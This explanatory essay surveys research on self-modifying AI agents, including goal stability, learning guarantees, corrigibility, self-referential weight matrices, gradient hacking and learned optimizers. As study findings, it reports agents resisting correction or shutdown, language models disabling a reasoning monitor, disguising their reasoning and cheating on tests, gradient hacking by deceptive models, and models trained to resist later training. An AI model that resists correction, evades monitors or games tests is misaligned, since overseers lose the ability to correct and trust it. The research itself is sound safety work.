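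Realistic agents also have faults. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned about human values, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning, because learning would change the function it now uses to judge the future. It may also remove its tendency to explore, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

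### Trust without proof

A realistic agent must estimate what its future self will achieve, which requires Vingean reflection if that self is more capable. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which the agent can trust that self. They rely on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If "proves" becomes "gives a probability of at least 90%", one step in the derivation of the Löbian obstacle fails, because an agent that is 90% sure of $A$, and 90% sure that $A$ implies $B$, may be only 80% sure of $B$. Removing this obstacle doesn't show that probabilistic agents tile.

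Demski and colleagues study updateless agents, which take the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. An updateless agent calculates expected utility using its prior, the probabilities it started with, without revising them in light of what it observes. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses, because paying can now only lose it money. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 100 - \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 45$ dollars, so the same agent would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing the rewrite.

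One version of updateless decision theory, known as UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy in a single calculation:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \text{I follow } \pi\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prior. Demski and colleagues show that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. For each such policy, they construct one that produces the same outward behavior without modifying the agent. For instance, instead of rewiring itself, a robot could pretend to use the soldering iron and then behave as if it had been rewired. If utility depends only on outward behavior, the two policies have the same expected utility. The agent may still be indifferent between them, as the ignorant agent was, but it has now accounted for how the change would affect its behavior, so it expects to lose no utility by making the change.

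Demski and colleagues use the term "fairness" for the assumption that the environment responds only to an agent's outward behavior. The assumption fails if the environment punishes an agent for being written in C++ rather than Python. The construction also requires every self-modification to be certain to work, and it rules out endless loops of self-modification.

They consider this theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation never has to trust a later self, and no practical agent could do the calculation. UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it chooses its response to one observation at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice. It knows which round it is in, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for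 pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes with probability $q$ that it presses red in the other round, red is worth $5q$ and green $10(1-q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds, and would then have a good reason to modify itself.

One way to rule out such cases is to assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as its own choice. Together with fairness, this assumption implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to assuming that the agent considers its own decisions good. They prove the same result in their main theorem from five narrower assumptions, each of which can fail.

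| Assumption | What it requires | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each change affects the response to exactly one other observation and forces no further changes | An edit to a network's weights alters its responses to many inputs |
| Fine-grained fairness | A real change is worth no more or less than a pretended change plus the new behavior | The new circuit also uses less electricity |
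| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "whatever my calculation picks" at least as highly as the best specific action | A chess player rates one move at 0.9 but expects only 0.7 from whatever they will pick under time pressure |
| Action coordination | The best response to one observation is also part of the best pair of responses | The red and green buttons |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its own decision rule | A hardware fault could change its choice |

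Under these assumptions, the agent can trust a later choice without knowing what it will be. However, the third assumption requires the agent to know how good that choice will be, which removes much of the benefit, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge.

That would be easy for a logically omniscient agent, which knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including the result of any calculation it might run. Real agents have to do the calculations. Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet settled. Such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which is a serious problem for an updateless agent because it keeps relying on its prior. The researchers want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous. They conjecture conditions that might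 achieve this but have no theorem, and they call even the results above mathematical sketches.

They also expect that any realistic theorem about learning agents will have to limit self-modification in some way. An agent cannot learn whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Keeping a goal and losing the ability to learn

An agent could satisfy all these conditions for keeping its goal and still become worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, divide a self-modifying agent into five parts that it might edit:

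- the learning algorithm, including its update rule and step sizes;
- the representation, which determines the set of models it can choose from;
- the architecture, meaning how its components connect;
- the substrate, the kind of machine it runs on;
- the metacognitive part, which selects and approves edits.

Like a Gödel machine, the agent edits itself only after proving that the edit raises its utility, but here the increase must be immediate. Wang and colleagues then examine how these edits affect the agent's ability to learn.

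Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A family of models is learnable in this sense if a fixed number of examples, drawn independently from the same source, is enough to find, with high probability, a model almost as accurate as the best in the family. The same number must be enough whatever the source is. Whether this is possible depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, which is the largest number of data points that models in the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer yes if $x$ is at least $k$" have VC dimension 1. With VC dimension $K$, about $(K + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best accuracy with probability $1-\delta$, ignoring constants and minor factors.

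The 2025 paper concludes that learning guarantees survive self-modification exactly when there is a single finite limit on the VC dimension of every family the agent can reach. Without such a limit, the number of examples needed can grow forever. A later version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), corrects the condition by applying it to all the reachable families combined:

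$$\text{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H \text{ reachable}} H\Big) < \infty$$

The correction matters because small families of models can combine into a large one. A family with a single model has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can reach every such family can reach every possible labeling of the data. Edits to the architecture or the approval process matter because they affect which models the agent can reach. Changing the learning algorithm alone cannot repair a family of infinite capacity.

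To show how an agent can cross this boundary, Wang and colleagues give it the utility function

$$u = \alpha\,\big(1 - \hat{R}_S(h)\big) + \beta\, g\big(\text{VC}(H)\big)$$

where $\hat{R}_S(h)$ is the error of its current model $h$ on the training data $S$, and $g$ rewards greater capacity. Suppose that the agent has 100 training examples. It can enlarge its family of models until some member fits any labels those examples could have had. Its training error falls to zero and its capacity score rises, so it can prove that the edit raises utility. But a perfect fit is now little evidence that the model will be right about the next example. The agent can repeat such edits forever, and $u$ never changes.

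The written goal is perfectly stable in this example, and even a realistic agent would make the same edits. But the goal rewards capacity and fit to past data, neither of which guarantees accuracy on new data. A realistic agent that valued future accuracy, and could predict it well, would have a reason to refuse the edits. Wang and colleagues argue that the boundary applies even without a reward for capacity, because any agent free to increase its capacity without limit can cross it. This shows only that such an agent might cross the boundary, since their proof that the agent will keep increasing its capacity relies on the reward.

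Loss of learning would also affect human oversight. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on this analysis and treats human feedback, written principles and similar safeguards as signals from which the agent must learn. After enough self-edits, the agent may no longer be able to generalize from a limited number of corrections. This could happen even if the agent has no wish to avoid correction, unlike the realistic agent, which stops learning in order to protect its values.

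Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates to prevent this. An edit must keep the agent within a family $G$ of capacity at most $K(m)$, fixed in advance for $m$ training examples. It must also reduce error on separate validation data $V$ by a sufficient margin:

$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

The test allows for an error of up to $\varepsilon_V$ in each of the old and new measurements, so an edit that passes lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, with high probability. This also limits the number of edits. For example, an agent that starts with an error of 0.40, in a family whose best model has an error of 0.10, can make at most 30 edits if $\tau$ is 0.01.

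The gate can be very strict. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon_V$ is about $\sqrt{(K + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $K$ is the capacity and $n$ is the number of validation examples. With $K = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is roughly 0.1, and an edit would have to cut the measured error by more than twice that, or 20 percentage points. The best edit in the experiment by Fan and colleagues gained 6.6 points and would not pass at these settings.

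In the 2025 paper's experiments, an agent that kept expanding its family of models ended with a test loss of 0.409. The two-gate agent accepted a few early edits, stopped, and ended at 0.350. The first agent's loss was about 17% higher, which fits the theory but is far from a collapse. In another experiment, the agents kept the same family of models and changed only how long they trained. The agent with a limit on its total training steps had a smaller gap between training and test performance than the one that kept training.

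Modern neural networks often generalize well even though they can memorize their training data. PAC guarantees cover the worst possible source of data, so losing the guarantee does not mean that learning will fail on a real one. Wang and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the risk accumulates over hundreds of edits, but their theorems don't establish this for ordinary data.

The later version also makes clear that the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot edit the part that approves edits, or if every permitted edit to that part preserves the same limit on capacity.

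For networks that change their weights while running, the more relevant result concerns step sizes. If the family of models stays fixed and the agent learns by gradient steps on randomly chosen training examples, the expected gap between training and test error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{M e^{\beta M}}{m}, \qquad M = \sum_t \eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. A cap on the total $M$ therefore limits the gap. The proof requires the schedule of step sizes to stay the same when one training example changes. The layer in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* predicts its step size from each token, so the bound does not cover it.

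### Goals that accept updates

Much of the theory treats a lasting goal as the desired result, which makes sense only if the goal is right. Designers may write the goal incorrectly, training may instill a different one, or people may change their minds. An agent is corrigible if its goal gives it no reason to avoid changes that people request through designated channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one.

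In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid must reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. If the direct route is worth 10 when the agent refuses any request and 5 when it accepts, and a detour to press the button is worth 8, the agent will go straight to the target and refuse to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it will press the button. If they reward it heavily for shutting down, it may walk back and forth to trigger a request.

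The transformation first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one. It then replaces the reward for taking an action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$R_C = Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent accepts updates}]$$

$Q_G$ is the predicted long-term value of the action under the original goal $G$, calculated as if the agent refused updates. The agent receives this value whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting requests is now worth 10.1, compared with 10 for taking the same route and refusing, and 8.1 for the detour. The agent also maximizes only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal for later. Its choices still account for long-term consequences because $Q_G$ includes them.

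Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, up to the first update request, the agent does as well by the original goal as it did before the goal was changed. The proof requires that the original goal not value the agent's having that goal, and that the world respond to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its goal is. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so rewriting its own reward, as the hedonistic chess agent did, would come too late to earn it anything.

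The method has to be extended to cover successors. The extended version also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and penalizes it for creating agents that would not pass corrigibility on. This works in the model because Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. In practice, identifying those actions may be a large part of the problem.

In a grid experiment based on the shutdown example, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents from the other training methods almost never did. In a second experiment, an agent picked fruit and could trigger a change to its goal by picking unripe fruit under supervision. A large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation overall, but it led the agent to pass over nearby ripe fruit to trigger an update.

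Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could complete only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on the tests about 92% of the time, as expected, because the method keeps the original goal of passing the tests. Since the experiment changed only the prompt, it shows that models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not whether training would make them lastingly corrigible.

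A corrigible agent also accepts bad updates from whoever controls the designated channel, so Hudson calls for rules on who may use it and for what. The method requires a channel separate from the agent's other inputs and a point at which the agent accepts or refuses an update. The layer built by Sun and colleagues has neither, so a developer's correction would change its weights the same way any other text would.

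## A weight matrix that rewrites itself

In Sun and colleagues' layer, text changes one set of weights, while the matrices that control those changes stay fixed. A self-referential weight matrix instead produces both the network's answers and the changes to itself, so each change can affect how the next one is made. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later proposed the Gödel machine, described such a network in the early 1990s. In 2022 he and three colleagues built a version that worked on standard tests.

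### One network that writes another's weights

The idea grew out of the fast weight programmer, a system in which one network generates changes to the weights of another as data comes in, as defined by Irie and Gershman (2025) in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. Ordinary training sets the weights of the first (slow) network, which usually stay fixed afterwards, while the weights of the second (fast) network can change with every input. Schmidhuber's 1992 paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* presented this as an alternative to recurrent networks, which carry information forward in the activity of their units. Weights can hold more information, since a layer with $d$ units can have about $d^2$ weights.

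A slow network that produced a separate number for every fast weight would need an enormous output. Most designs avoid this with an outer product. The slow network produces two short vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the system adds the matrix $v k^\top$ to the fast weights. If $k$ has length 1 and the fast weights were all zero before, multiplying the new weight matrix by $k$ returns $v$, so the weights work as a memory that stores values under keys. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a Transformer's attention does the same calculation without the softmax, the function that concentrates attention on the highest-scoring earlier tokens.

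Simply adding new pairs causes errors. If the system stores the same pair twice, as Irie and Gershman point out, a lookup returns $2v$. Keys also interfere with one another unless they are at right angles, and a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. Schlag and colleagues therefore used the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

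The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and the one already stored at that key. If the key has length 1, a lookup after the update returns

$$\eta_t\, v_t + (1-\eta_t)\, v_{\text{old}}$$

A learning rate $\eta_t$ of 1 replaces the old value with the new one, and a rate of 0 leaves the old value unchanged. If the memory holds 10 and the new value is 20, a rate of 0.25 gives 12.5. In Schlag and colleagues' DeltaNet, the slow network also produces the learning rate, so the rate can differ between tokens. The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the stored and new values, so it closely resembles the update in Sun and colleagues' layer.

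### From addresses to four equations

DeltaNet's slow weights stay fixed while it runs. A third network could rewrite them, but its own weights would then be fixed, and adding more levels would still leave the top one fixed. In his own history of the subject, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), Schmidhuber dates his solution to 1992, when he made the slow and fast networks the same network.

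The following year, Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, gave every connection in a network a binary address. Some output units select a connection to inspect, and its current weight then appears at an input unit. Others select a connection to change:

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t)\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\text{mod}(t)$ is the address that the network outputs and $\Delta(t)$ is the size of the change. The function $g$ is 1 if the addresses match and close to 0 if they don't. Twenty output units can address any of a million connections, including those that produce the addresses. The network also receives its own errors as input, because otherwise it could not learn a better way to use them.

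Gradient descent trains only the weights the network starts with. Schmidhuber presented the design as a thought experiment and reported no tests. He acknowledged that training would require a lot of computation, with the amount per time step growing faster than the square of the number of connections, and that it could easily get stuck in poor solutions.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the addresses with keys and the delta rule. When an input $x_t$ arrives, the matrix $W$ goes through four steps:

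$$\begin{aligned}
y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t &= W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)\\
\bar v_t &= W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t)\\
v_t &= W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)\\
W_t &= W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^\top
\end{aligned}$$

The first line multiplies the input by the matrix and splits the result into an answer $y_t$, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a number $\beta_t$. The second looks up the value already stored at the key. The third uses the query to look up another value, which becomes the new value for the key. The fourth line is the delta rule. The function $\sigma$ squashes $\beta_t$ into a learning rate between 0 and 1, and $\phi$ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1.

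The last line updates $W$, including the rows that produce the key, the query and the learning rate. One update can therefore affect where the next update goes, what it writes and how strongly. In the version that Irie and colleagues tested, the matrix outputs four learning rates, one for each group of rows (those that produce answers, keys, queries and learning rates).

Parts of the procedure stay fixed while it runs, although Irie and colleagues describe the matrix as able to modify all of itself. The matrix cannot change the form of the delta rule, so every update blends an old value with a new one, and it cannot change the squashing functions $\sigma$ and $\phi$. The starting matrix $W_0$ stays the same, and the network returns to it for each new sequence or game. In this layer, the outer loop trains only $W_0$, using gradient descent, so $W_0$ has to contain both the network's first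 answers and its first method of changing itself. The layers around the matrix, such as those that process images, are also fixed after training.

A Gödel machine could rewrite more than the self-referential matrix can, but only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. The matrix makes every change without evaluating it. Irie and colleagues note that nothing guarantees these changes will preserve its training objective in the long run.

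### What the experiments found

Irie and colleagues first tested whether the matrix could learn new categories from a few examples. In each trial, the network saw one or five labeled images from each of five categories and then had to label another image. The images were handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset or color photographs from Mini-ImageNet. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. No gradient descent took place during a trial, so the network had to store what it learned in its changing matrix.

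| Test | Self-referential matrix | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per category | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per category | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per category | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Two datasets in sequence: Omniglot, shown first | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| Two datasets in sequence: Mini-ImageNet, shown second | 53.3% | 50.4% |
| Six ProcGen games, new levels (normalized score) | 20.0 | 18.6 |

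With a single dataset, self-reference made little difference to accuracy, although the self-referential network had fewer trainable parameters on Mini-ImageNet than DeltaNet (3.6 million versus 5.5 million). HyperTransformer, a method designed for this kind of task, did better than both and reached 67.1% with five examples. Training was also unreliable, and for many settings some runs stayed near 20% accuracy throughout.

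The second test changed the task partway through. The network labeled a stream of images and received each correct label one step late. After about 75 images, the stream switched from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet. The self-referential matrix then averaged 53.3% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for DeltaNet, and by the tenth photograph of each category it led 58.0% to 54.8%. Irie and colleagues attribute this to rapid adaptation, but most of the lead must have another cause, because the matrix led by almost as much, 53.5% to 50.7%, when Mini-ImageNet came first. The Omniglot results fit their explanation better, though the effect is small. The matrix's lead there grew from 0.1 percentage points when Omniglot came first to 0.7 when it came second.

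In the third test, a single network trained on six video games from ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically. On levels it had not seen, the self-referential network scored 20.0 and DeltaNet 18.6, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.7, so the difference may be due to chance. The same network without self-modification scored 15.3. The difference between the networks with and without self-modification was especially large in one game, Bigfish, where they scored 9.0 and 4.7 after training on all six games. The network without self-modification scored 15.8 when it trained on Bigfish alone.

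Irie and colleagues also trained a version that discarded its weight changes every 50 steps. It scored 16.1, about the same as the network that could not modify itself, so the benefit depended on changes that lasted more than 50 steps. They did not track how long any particular feature of the matrix persisted.

### What later work added

The delta rule is used much more widely than self-reference. Researchers found a way to train DeltaNet on many positions in a sequence at once, which makes it practical for large language models. Irie and Gershman write that merging the slow and fast networks allows more kinds of computation but makes training inefficient. The matrix has to finish one update before it can produce the key and learning rate for the next.

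A later variant, Gated DeltaNet, adds a decay factor that shrinks everything in the memory at each step. The language models that Fan and colleagues tested contain Gated DeltaNet layers. So while their 27-billion-parameter model was reasoning about how to edit its permanent weights, it was already using a partly learned rule to change some fast weights as it read.

Work on self-reference has continued on a smaller scale. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists recurrent versions of the 2022 matrix, as well as networks trained to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The Hope architecture in *Nested Learning* also builds on the idea. The networks in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) change the parameters of copies of themselves, and evolution replaces gradient descent. *Self-WSP* (2026) points out that self-referential matrices must be trained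 specifically to change themselves, whereas a general language model can edit its weights when instructed in ordinary language.

### How a low learning rate protects a weight

A matrix that sets its own learning rate can preserve part of its contents without having any goal of doing so. Suppose the network repeatedly overwrites the value at one key of length 1. After $n$ updates at learning rate $\eta$, the share of the original value that remains is

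$$(1-\eta)^n$$

At a rate of 0.01, this is $0.99^{20}$ after 20 updates, or about 82%. At a rate of 0.5, it is about one millionth.

In DeltaNet, fixed weights determine the learning rate, whereas in the self-referential matrix, the rows that determine the learning rate are themselves updated at that rate. An update that lowers the rate therefore also slows the replacement of those rows, so weights that produce a low rate will tend to outlast others.

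The protection from a low learning rate wears off unless the network keeps renewing it. As a simple case, suppose that the input and the key are the same vector of length 1, that one learning rate applies to the whole matrix, and that the network always writes a value of 0 for $\beta$, which corresponds to a rate of 0.5. A rate that starts at 0.01 then rises slowly at first and faster later, reaching 0.04 after 20 updates, 0.25 after 30 and 0.44 after 34. After 20 updates, other values at that key would keep 68% of their original content, compared with 82% if the rate had stayed at 0.01.

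The equations also allow values to last when the learning rate is high. If the key and the query are identical, then $v_t$ equals $\bar v_t$ and the matrix doesn't change at all. The key's length matters too, because each update removes a share $\eta\lVert\phi(k)\rVert^2$ of the old value. The components of $\phi(k)$ add up to 1, so its length is less than 1 unless a single component has all the weight. If 16 components share the weight equally, a stored value keeps about 53% after 20 updates at a rate of 0.5. Irie and Gershman now recommend scaling keys to length 1, which removes this effect. (Without any such limit, long keys can make stored values grow out of control.)

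There is no evidence that low learning rates protected the contents of the 2022 matrix. In the ProcGen experiments, all four rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. At those rates, one update at a key of length 1 removes at least half of the old value. A rate of 0.01 would require a $\beta$ of about −4.6, whereas the observed rates correspond to a $\beta$ between 0 and about 0.6. Irie and colleagues caution that how much the matrix changes also depends on the keys and queries. In a Gated DeltaNet, a low learning rate alone would not preserve a value, because the decay factor would still shrink it.

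### Gradient hacking

A model that deliberately influenced its own training could also preserve some of its features. Evan Hubinger named this possibility in a 2019 post, *Gradient hacking*. The post considers a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer, a model whose objective differs from the training objective but which performs well so that training will not change its own. Such a model might act to influence how gradient descent updates it. For example, it could check whether its objective had changed and perform very badly if it had. Small changes to the objective would then increase the loss, and gradient descent would avoid them.

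A simplified loss function shows both how this could work and why it might fail. Let the number $g$ represent the model's objective and $g_0$ the version it protects. Suppose that training would otherwise push $g$ upward with strength $s$, and let $C$ be how severely the model punishes a change:

$$L = -s\,g + C\,(g-g_0)^2$$

Gradient descent on $g$ stops at $g_0 + s/(2C)$. With $s = 1$ and $C = 50$, the objective moves by only 0.01. But $C$ also depends on the model's weights, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $C$ is $(g-g_0)^2$, which is positive once the objective has moved. Gradient descent therefore lowers $C$ too, weakening the check slowly at first and then faster as the objective moves further.

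Hubinger accepts that gradient descent would probably remove a check that was making the model fail, but he argues that the model could avoid reaching that point. One commenter replied that a check with a sharp threshold would not work either, because the gradient would not indicate that the threshold was near. Training could then step across it, and the model would start to fail.

The evidence for gradient hacking is weak. Another commenter trained a small network to misread certain handwritten digits and tried to eliminate the gradients that would correct the mistake. Further training corrected it anyway, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard to prevent this. Conjecture's *gradient hacking is extremely difficult* reaches the conclusion in its title for an ideal form of gradient descent, but identifies possible weaknesses in practical training. For instance, engineers usually limit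 the size of each update, so a model with extremely large weights might change very little. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) considers gradient hacking highly unlikely before models can reason at length without intermediate text.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Jang, Falck and colleagues trained language models to resist later reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions it would reward. They also found that some frontier models reason about doing this when they have enough information about their training.

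Most models also lack access to their own weights, which *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes as one barrier to gradient hacking. It suggests testing whether a model can do it by giving the model access and asking it to edit its weights so that later training has a particular result. Fan and colleagues have since given models this access, but they didn't train the models after the edits. Their largest model repaired a copy of itself in which they had replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise, raising the copy's accuracy on mathematics problems from 0% to 33%. Hubinger calls direct editing of this kind "normal hacking" rather than gradient hacking.

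The following comparison between self-set learning rates and gradient hacking is analysis, not an experimental result. Both can make a feature last, but a low learning rate protects stored values from the inner loop, while gradient hacking would protect an objective from the outer loop. A low rate makes a stored value easier for the outer loop to change. In the simple case above, the factor $(1-\eta)^n$ also measures how much the final value depends on the starting one. If training raises the starting value by 1, the value after 20 updates rises by 0.82 at a rate of 0.01, but by only a millionth at a rate of 0.5.

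Gradient hacking also requires an objective and some understanding of how training works, whereas a low learning rate requires neither. A feature that survives many updates is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network is trying to keep it. Researchers could look for the cause by rerunning the same inputs with the learning rate held at 0.5. If the feature disappears, the low rate was preserving it. If it survives, they could check whether the updates go to other keys, or whether the keys and queries have become nearly identical. Even then, the outer loop may have favored that arrangement only because retaining the feature improved performance on the training tasks.

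## Optimizers stacked on optimizers

The self-referential matrix changes itself while it runs, but its starting weights come from ordinary gradient descent, an outer loop that engineers write and tune by hand. In 2021 and 2022, three groups tried to make the outer loop tune itself, train itself or become unnecessary. Newer systems have since taken up each idea. In all of these systems, a top-level component stays fixed and determines which changes count as improvements.

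### Step sizes that tune step sizes

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the step size, that a person chooses before training starts. In AIhub's *#NeurIPS2022 outstanding paper* (2022), Kartik Chandra and three co-authors compare them to the oven temperature and baking time for a cake, which can be hard to get right even after much trial and error. *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses gradient descent to adjust its own step size, a second gradient descent to adjust the settings of the first, and so on up a stack.

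In a stack of three levels, $\alpha$ is the step size for the weights $w$, $\kappa$ is the step size for $\alpha$, and $\mu$ is the step size for $\kappa$. A person picks $\mu$, which never changes. If $f$ is the loss and $g_i$ its gradient at $w_i$, each training step works from the top down:

$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa_{i+1} &= \kappa_i - \mu\,\frac{\partial f(w_i)}{\partial \kappa_i}\\
\alpha_{i+1} &= \alpha_i - \kappa_{i+1}\,\frac{\partial f(w_i)}{\partial \alpha_i}\\
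w_{i+1} &= w_i - \alpha_{i+1}\,g_i
\end{aligned}$$

The chain rule gives the two derivatives. The current weights depend on $\alpha_i$ through the last weight update, and $\alpha_i$ depends on $\kappa_i$ through the last step-size update, so

$$h_i = \frac{\partial f(w_i)}{\partial \alpha_i} = -\,g_i\cdot g_{i-1}, \qquad \frac{\partial f(w_i)}{\partial \kappa_i} = -\,h_i\,h_{i-1}$$

If two gradients in a row point the same way, the last step was too short, so $\alpha$ rises. If two updates in a row push $\alpha$ the same way, $\kappa$ rises.

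For example, suppose the loss is $w^2/2$, whose gradient is $w$, and training starts with $w = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, and $\kappa$ and $\mu$ both at 0.01. The first step takes $w$ to 0.9, and $h = -0.9$ raises $\alpha$ to 0.109. The second step takes $w$ to about 0.80, with $h = -0.72$. Both values of $h$ are negative, so $\kappa$ rises to about 0.0165, and $\alpha$ rises to 0.121. With only two levels, $\alpha$ would have risen to 0.116. Software can calculate such derivatives automatically for a stack of any height.

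Adding one level of optimizer to a small network that reads handwritten digits cut its error from 8.99% to 4.81%. Chandra and colleagues also used Adam, a popular hand-designed optimizer, to train a network to predict the next character in a text by Tolstoy. The table gives the network's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next character, so lower is better.

| Initial step size | Adam alone | Adam with one tuning level |
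|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (too low) | 8.71 | 6.51 |
| 0.002 (an expert's choice) | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| 0.01 (too high) | 5.77 | 5.45 |

Only the gain in the first row is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The extra level mostly corrects a bad choice and adds little to a good one.

With more levels of tuning, training can recover from worse initial step sizes. When the researchers adapted a large image network to a new dataset with a step size of $10^{-6}$, it got 91.5% of the images wrong. Adding one tuning level reduced the error to 11%, whether the step size started at $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-4}$. A second level also allowed significant progress from $10^{-2}$. Each level added only 1–2% to the running time. In an early version of the paper, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) had found that each extra level reduced sensitivity to the starting value by roughly a factor of ten, until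 the benefit leveled off at five or six levels. The extra levels helped only when the starting value was too small. No stack recovered from a step size above 100, probably because such large steps make the loss too erratic to learn from.

Every level in the stack follows the derivative of the same loss $f$. A taller stack makes the choice of $\mu$ matter less, but the choice of $f$ matters just as much, and if $f$ is the wrong loss, the stack will reduce it more efficiently. Each derivative also measures only how a setting affected the latest loss, so the stack optimizes just one step ahead. Chandra and colleagues mention earlier work that found a bias toward short-term gains in a related method.

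In *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the fixed loss as a safeguard and give the first rigorous convergence analysis of the two-level method, for smooth, bowl-shaped losses. They found that the loss could shoot up to $10^{30}$ early in training and still come down quickly later. They attribute this to the method having to learn good step sizes first. The bound on the total penalty from this learning grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the bound on the average penalty per step is a tenth as large over 10,000 steps as over 100.

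To prevent the explosion, Chu and colleagues use a "null step", in which the algorithm calculates new weights but keeps the old ones if the loss has not fallen. This is a simple version of testing a successor before adopting it. The check covers only the weights. The step size changes even when the algorithm rejects the new weights, which is how the method keeps learning. *A Trainable Optimizer* (2025) also trains a model and its optimization strategy together, with proofs that the model's weights and the error in its approximate gradients both converge.

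### Optimizers that train one another

In such a stack, people still write the formula at each level. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a neural network that produces the changes to another network's weights. Researchers usually train this network with a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reported that a finished learned optimizer could train new ones from scratch, and compared this to a compiler compiling its own source code.

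In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained ten learned optimizers from random weights, without using Adam even at the start. They trained each one on a large collection of problems, such as classifying images and modeling language. An outer loss measured how well each optimizer did, and another optimizer from the group used the gradient of that loss to update that optimizer's weights.

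At first, the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, because they and their teachers were all random networks. But any optimizer that improved also became a better teacher. After some days, the group matched a version of Adam that used a single step size for all tasks. In the end, it outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned Adam's step size separately for each task. The run took ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

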